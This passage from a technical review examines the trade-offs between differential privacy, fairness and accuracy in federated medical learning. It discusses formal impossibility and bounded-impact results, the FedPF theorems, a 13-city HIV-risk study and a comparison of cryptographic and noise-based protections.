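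The argument therefore holds only when the privacy budget is strict, all the hospitals share one model, a small hospital has unusual patients, and the fairness standard gives priority to the worst-off hospital.

### Proofs that exact fairness and privacy conflict

Formal results on privacy and fairness mostly concern groups of patients, such as men and women, rather than hospitals. Watson (2026) argues in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* that researchers have concentrated on how much differential privacy reduces accuracy and have neglected fairness.

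The best-known result comes from Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*. They concluded that differential privacy sometimes makes it impossible for a model to have exactly equal false-positive rates, or exactly equal false-negative rates, in two groups, even when the training procedure has access to data on the whole population and so has no sampling error.

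In *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Agarwal identifies a gap in an earlier proof, which relies on two groups having different true-positive rates in a constructed example when both rates are actually 1. Agarwal then proves the stronger result that if a training procedure satisfies differential privacy with $\delta = 0$ and always produces a model that is at least approximately fair, that model must give everyone the same answer.

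To prove this, suppose the procedure can produce some model $h$ from one dataset. We can turn that dataset into any other by changing one record at a time. Each change can lower the probability of getting $h$, but when $\delta = 0$ it cannot lower it to zero. The procedure can therefore produce $h$ from every possible dataset, so $h$ must be fair on all of them.

Suppose $h$ calls a woman with one record healthy and a man with another record ill, and that in some dataset nearly all the women have that woman's record but are ill, while nearly all the men have that man's record but are healthy. The model misses almost every sick woman and raises a false alarm for almost every healthy man, so it isn't fair on this dataset. A dataset like this exists for any model that gives two patients different answers, so only models that give everyone the same answer can be fair on every dataset.

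This proof depends on probabilities that are tiny but not zero. If a procedure with an ε of 1 always produces $h$ from one set of 100 patients, it must also produce $h$ from a completely different set with a probability of at least $e^{-100}$, or about $4\times10^{-44}$. An unfair model this rare would not worry any hospital. With DP-SGD, $\delta$ is usually around $10^{-5}$, so the probability can be zero and the proof no longer works.

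Agarwal suggests relaxing the requirement either by considering only realistic populations or by accepting a procedure that is fair with high probability. Cummings and colleagues had already shown that the second approach can work. Their paper, which also contains their impossibility result, gives an efficient algorithm that is private, approximately fair with high probability, and accurate.

Accuracy and fairness can conflict even without a privacy requirement. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) proves that, for certain populations, any model with exactly equal true-positive rates across groups is no more accurate than one that gives everyone the same answer. Privacy and exact fairness are compatible in some settings. *Improving Fairness and Privacy in Selection Problems* (2020) describes one in which an algorithm selects people partly at random,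 although its accuracy falls as privacy becomes stricter.

*Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) presents two algorithms that combine differential privacy with similar false-positive and false-negative rates across groups. Only one of them requires a patient's group as an input when making a prediction. The trade-offs between privacy, accuracy and fairness can be milder when the model may use the group. Using a patient's ethnicity in this way is contentious, but few people would object to a model that uses the hospital it is running in. Fairness between hospitals may therefore be easier to combine with privacy than fairness between ethnic groups.

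### Limits on how much privacy can change fairness

Approximate fairness can also require giving up accuracy. *How unfair is private learning ?* (2022) proves that private algorithms that are accurate overall can be unavoidably less accurate for a minority. Under very strict privacy, they can close this gap only by becoming inaccurate. Privacy similarly limits what a model can learn from two patients with a rare disease.

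Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022) argue in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* that such impossibility results usually concern unrealistic cases. They calculated how much less fair a private model can be than the same model trained without noise, rather than trying to make the private model fair.

Their proof uses the confidence margin $\rho$, which is the model's score for a patient's correct diagnosis minus its highest score for a wrong one. Let $h$ be the ordinary model and $h'$ the private one, and let $L$ be the most that the margin can change per unit of distance between the two models' parameters. If a patient's margin is larger than $L$ times that distance, both models give her the same diagnosis. For any group $g$, therefore,

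$$\big|\text{accuracy}_g(h)-\text{accuracy}_g(h')\big| \;\le\; \Pr\big(|\rho|\le L\,\lVert h-h'\rVert \;\big|\; g\big).$$

Suppose the distance is 0.1 and $L$ is 2, so only patients with a margin within 0.2 of zero can get a different diagnosis. If 2% of men and 15% of women have margins in that range, accuracy can change by at most 2 points for men and 15 for women, and the gap between them can widen by at most 17 points.

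Mangold and colleagues then prove that the difference in fairness is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{p}/n$, where $p$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of records. Increasing the number of records from 100 to 10,000 makes the difference about 100 times smaller, while using 100 times as many parameters makes it about ten times larger.

This is one of the few formal results that also apply to hospitals, because $g$ can be any group, including everyone treated at C. The relevant $n$ is then the number of patients in the whole federation, so C's patients benefit from A's large cohort. They are still at risk if the model's predictions for many of them are uncertain.

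The $\sqrt{p}/n$ result requires an error function shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has one, but deep networks don't. The result also only compares the private model with the ordinary one, so if the ordinary model works badly for C, the private one probably will too.

### The FedPF theorems

*FedPF* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a federated method with theorems that cover privacy, fairness and accuracy together. But fairness in the paper means small gaps between demographic groups, and the privacy guarantee covers only the attribute that defines the groups, such as age or sex. It doesn't hide a patient's diagnosis or whether she was in the training data.

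Each participant protects the attribute by sometimes recording the wrong group. With two groups, it records the true one with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, which is 73% when ε is 1. Mixing up the groups brings their measured error rates closer together. If the groups are equally large and the model's error rates differ by 0.10, the measured difference will be about 0.046, so the model would pass a fairness test with a tolerance of 0.05.

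Sun and colleagues conclude that strict privacy can mask discrimination. This is true if nobody corrects for the mixing, but anyone who knows ε can divide the measured gap by 0.46 to estimate the real one. The correction also magnifies random error, so the federation would need nearly five times as many patients to measure the gap as precisely as it could without the mixing.

The paper also assumes that a federation can't reliably detect unfairness when ε is below a threshold. In this example the threshold is 0, but the paper's formula for the mixing gives about 1.1.

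The main theorem puts limits on FedPF's extra error $E$, which is how much larger its error is than that of the best model that meets both the privacy and the fairness requirement. Leaving out constants and the terms for ordinary sampling error, the limits are

$$E\;\lesssim\;\frac{T^{3/2}\,H\,B^2\,\varepsilon_f^4}{\varepsilon_p^2}, \qquad E\;\gtrsim\;\frac{G}{\sqrt m}\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon_f}-R .$$

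Here $\varepsilon_p$ is the privacy budget and $\varepsilon_f$ is the largest gap allowed between groups. $T$ is the number of rounds, $G$ the number of groups, $m$ the number of patients per participant and $R$ a measure of the model's flexibility. $B$ limits the fairness penalty, and $H$ combines the logarithmic factors.

These limits don't establish a three-way conflict. The best model's own error already includes any accuracy lost to the two requirements, so $E$ leaves that loss out. In the upper limit, stricter privacy increases the extra error, but stricter fairness, meaning a smaller $\varepsilon_f$, reduces it. Only the lower limit could show that a loss is unavoidable, and it doesn't contain $\varepsilon_p$. The paper also gives only sketches of the proofs.

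A second theorem allows for differences between participants by adding an error term $\Gamma T/N$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much the participants' gradients differ and $N$ is the number of participants. The theorem bounds the overall error, so it doesn't show whether a small hospital loses more than a large one.

Sun and colleagues tested FedPF on three non-medical datasets, with six small computers as participants. On a dataset for predicting income, the gap between age groups fell from 0.71 to 0.37 when privacy was loosened from an ε of 0.01 to 100, while accuracy stayed at about 84%. This fits the idea that privacy hinders fairness, but the results come from only three runs and have standard deviations of about 0.2. The paper's headline figure, a 42.9% reduction in discrimination, comes from a test without privacy protection.

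### HIV risk in thirteen cities

The study by Rahman and colleagues, published in October 2026, is the most direct test of the three aims on real health data. It drew on a survey of 4,716 men who have sex with men, carried out in 13 European cities in 2013 and 2014. The model used answers about age, sexual behaviour and drug use to predict who would test positive for HIV. Of the men surveyed, 10.5% tested positive. Privacy is especially important here, because anyone who learned that a man was in the data would also learn that he has sex with men.

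Each city acted as a separate participant. The researchers put half of the men in the test set and dropped many HIV-negative men from the training data to balance it, which left 59 to 127 men per city. They used the same noise multiplier throughout and reported the weakest privacy guarantee of any city.

| Training | Noise multiplier | Largest ε | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each city alone | none | – | 0.565 |
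| Federated, tuned | none | – | 0.628 |
| Federated, clipping only | none | – | 0.651 |
| Federated, private | 0.5 | 224 | 0.650 |
| Federated, private | 0.8 | 93 | 0.650 |
| Federated, private | 1.2 | 47 | 0.647 |
| Federated, private | 2.0 | 22 | 0.629 |
| Federated, private | about 4.4 | 8 | 0.553 |
| Federated, private | higher | 4 | 0.524 |

Privacy protection does not appear to reduce accuracy until ε falls below about 47, but an ε that high guarantees practically no privacy. At an ε of 8, the federated model did no better than models that each city trained alone without noise. Even that comparison may make the private model look better than it is, because the cities' own models were heavily overfitted. Rahman and colleagues conclude that training on these small cohorts did not give both useful accuracy and a meaningful privacy guarantee.

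At an ε of 8, the model was also too unpredictable to be of much use in a clinic. Over five training runs that differed only in their random choices, the share of HIV-positive men it flagged ranged from 12% to 73%.

The reported privacy budget was that of Bucharest, the smallest city, with 59 men. Its ε was 93 at a noise multiplier of 0.8. The researchers calculated that ε would have been about 20 for a city with 1,000 men and about 5 for one with 10,000. Protection was weak in the other cities too, since even the best-protected had budgets only 20% to 34% smaller than Bucharest's. Restoring the dropped HIV-negative men would have lowered the largest ε only from 93 to 77.

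When the researchers merged the 13 cities into two large participants and kept the same noise multiplier, the largest ε fell from 93 to 26, but the AUROC also fell, from 0.648 to 0.611. In practice, merging would require the cities to pool their records.

### A tuning error that looked like the cost of privacy

In the first version of the study, the private models scored close to 0.5 at every noise level because the learning rate, which sets how far the model moves at each step, was too low. The researchers mistakenly blamed the small cohorts. At a rate of 0.005, clipped updates barely changed the model, and it scored 0.534 even without noise. Raising the rate to 0.2 brought the private model to 0.650 with the same privacy budget, because a higher rate magnifies the useful signal and the noise equally.

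Poor tuning of the ordinary federated model can also make a private model look better than it is. The ordinary model scored only 0.607 at first, so the retuned private model appeared to beat it by 0.043. Tuning the ordinary model's learning rate as well removed about half of this advantage. The rest came from clipping, which seems to have helped training, though the researchers didn't investigate how.

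The low score at an ε of 8 remained after tuning, so it is better evidence that privacy protection reduces performance. But the study didn't try starting from pretrained parameters or giving cities different models. A much simpler model didn't help, at least at an ε of 22, where a private logistic regression scored 0.631 and the neural network 0.629.

Secure aggregation might help more. With it, 13 cities of similar size would each need only about $1/\sqrt{13}$, or 28%, of the noise they would need to protect their updates separately. Reaching an ε of 8 would then require a noise multiplier of about 1.2 per city instead of 4.4, and at 1.2 the study found no measurable loss of accuracy. This rough estimate assumes that the cities average their updates after every training step. An ε of 8 also still allows reliable membership inference.

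### No clear evidence on fairness between cities

Rahman and colleagues also checked how well the models worked in each city. Without private training, the federated model flagged anywhere from 7% of HIV-positive men in Sofia to 54% in Brighton, a gap of 47 percentage points. With private training at an ε of 93, the gap was 48 points. In the nine cities with at least ten HIV-positive men in the test data, the gap was 36 points without private training and 47 with it.

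The figures are too uncertain to show that privacy harms some cities more than others. Each city had between 4 and 35 HIV-positive men in its test data, and the typical confidence interval for the share flagged was 28 percentage points wide. The first version of the study reported that privacy narrowed one gap between cities and widened another. The researchers withdrew that conclusion after they corrected the training and added confidence intervals.

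The researchers also gave each city its own cut-off for calling someone high-risk. The gap in the share flagged grew slightly, from 47 to 50 percentage points, probably because each cut-off depended on so few HIV-positive men. Training included no fairness method, so the study can't show whether one would have helped. It also can't show what happens to fairness at a strict privacy budget, because the detailed comparison used an ε of 93.

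### Studies that report success on all three

Some researchers are more optimistic, but they often mean different things by privacy and fairness. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, a systematic review, reports that most federated imaging studies lost only a little accuracy compared with centralised training, and that fairness methods reduced gaps between demographic groups by 30% to 50%. These findings come from a collection of studies and don't show that any one model had a strict privacy guarantee, high accuracy and small gaps at the same time.

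Privacy can also mean only that the records stay where they are, which is a much weaker protection than differential privacy. *Towards fairness-aware and privacy-preserving enhanced collaborative learning for healthcare* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) presents federated learning as a way to learn from many kinds of patients without direct access to their records.

*Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, a 2025 conference paper by Wasif, Chen and colleagues, is the largest direct comparison. They combined differential privacy, homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation (in which participants split their updates into shares that reveal nothing on their own) with fairness methods such as q-fair training and Ditto. Their four datasets included 4,320 brain scans, which they divided between 50 simulated hospitals. In the harder version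 of this test, 80% of the people at some hospitals had Alzheimer's, while 80% at others were healthy.

They measured fairness by how much the model's error and accuracy varied between hospitals, which corresponds to the equal-performance standard. They measured privacy mainly by how well attacks worked. The table shows their results for the harder brain-scan test. A larger $q$ gives more weight to hospitals with high errors.

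| Protection | Variance in error, $q=0$ | Variance in error, $q=1$ | Variance in error, $q=10$ | Membership score, $q=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added by each hospital | 0.0009 | 0.0545 | 0.0080 | 0.71 |
| Homomorphic encryption | 0.0020 | 0.0456 | 0.0060 | 0.94 |
| Secure multi-party computation | 0.0834 | 0.0524 | 0.0104 | 0.77 |

Wasif and colleagues conclude that the two cryptographic methods give fairer results than differential privacy when hospitals differ. In this test, though, the model trained with differential privacy had the smallest variance at $q=0$. Membership scores were higher with the cryptographic methods, meaning that those models revealed more about who was in the training data. This is expected, because encryption doesn't protect the finished model.

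The two cryptographic methods should produce nearly the same model, since they only change how the server computes the total. Yet at $q=0$ the variance in error was about 40 times as large with one as with the other. That difference must come from chance or from how the researchers ran the tests, so smaller differences between encryption and noise are weak evidence of a real effect.

Many of the reported membership scores are also higher than the paper's definition allows. The paper defines the score as half the average difference between the model's confidence on training records and on new ones. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so the score can't exceed 0.5. The published algorithm leaves δ out of its noise formula and doesn't add up the privacy loss over the 20 rounds, so the stated ε values aren't reliable guarantees.

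The paper also reports that a looser privacy budget improves fairness, but its figures often show the opposite. When participants had different mixes of handwritten digits, the variance in error under q-fair training rose from 0.015 at an ε of 2 to 0.073 at a looser ε of 8. One possible reason is that heavy noise makes a model almost equally bad for everyone, which reduces the variance without helping any hospital.
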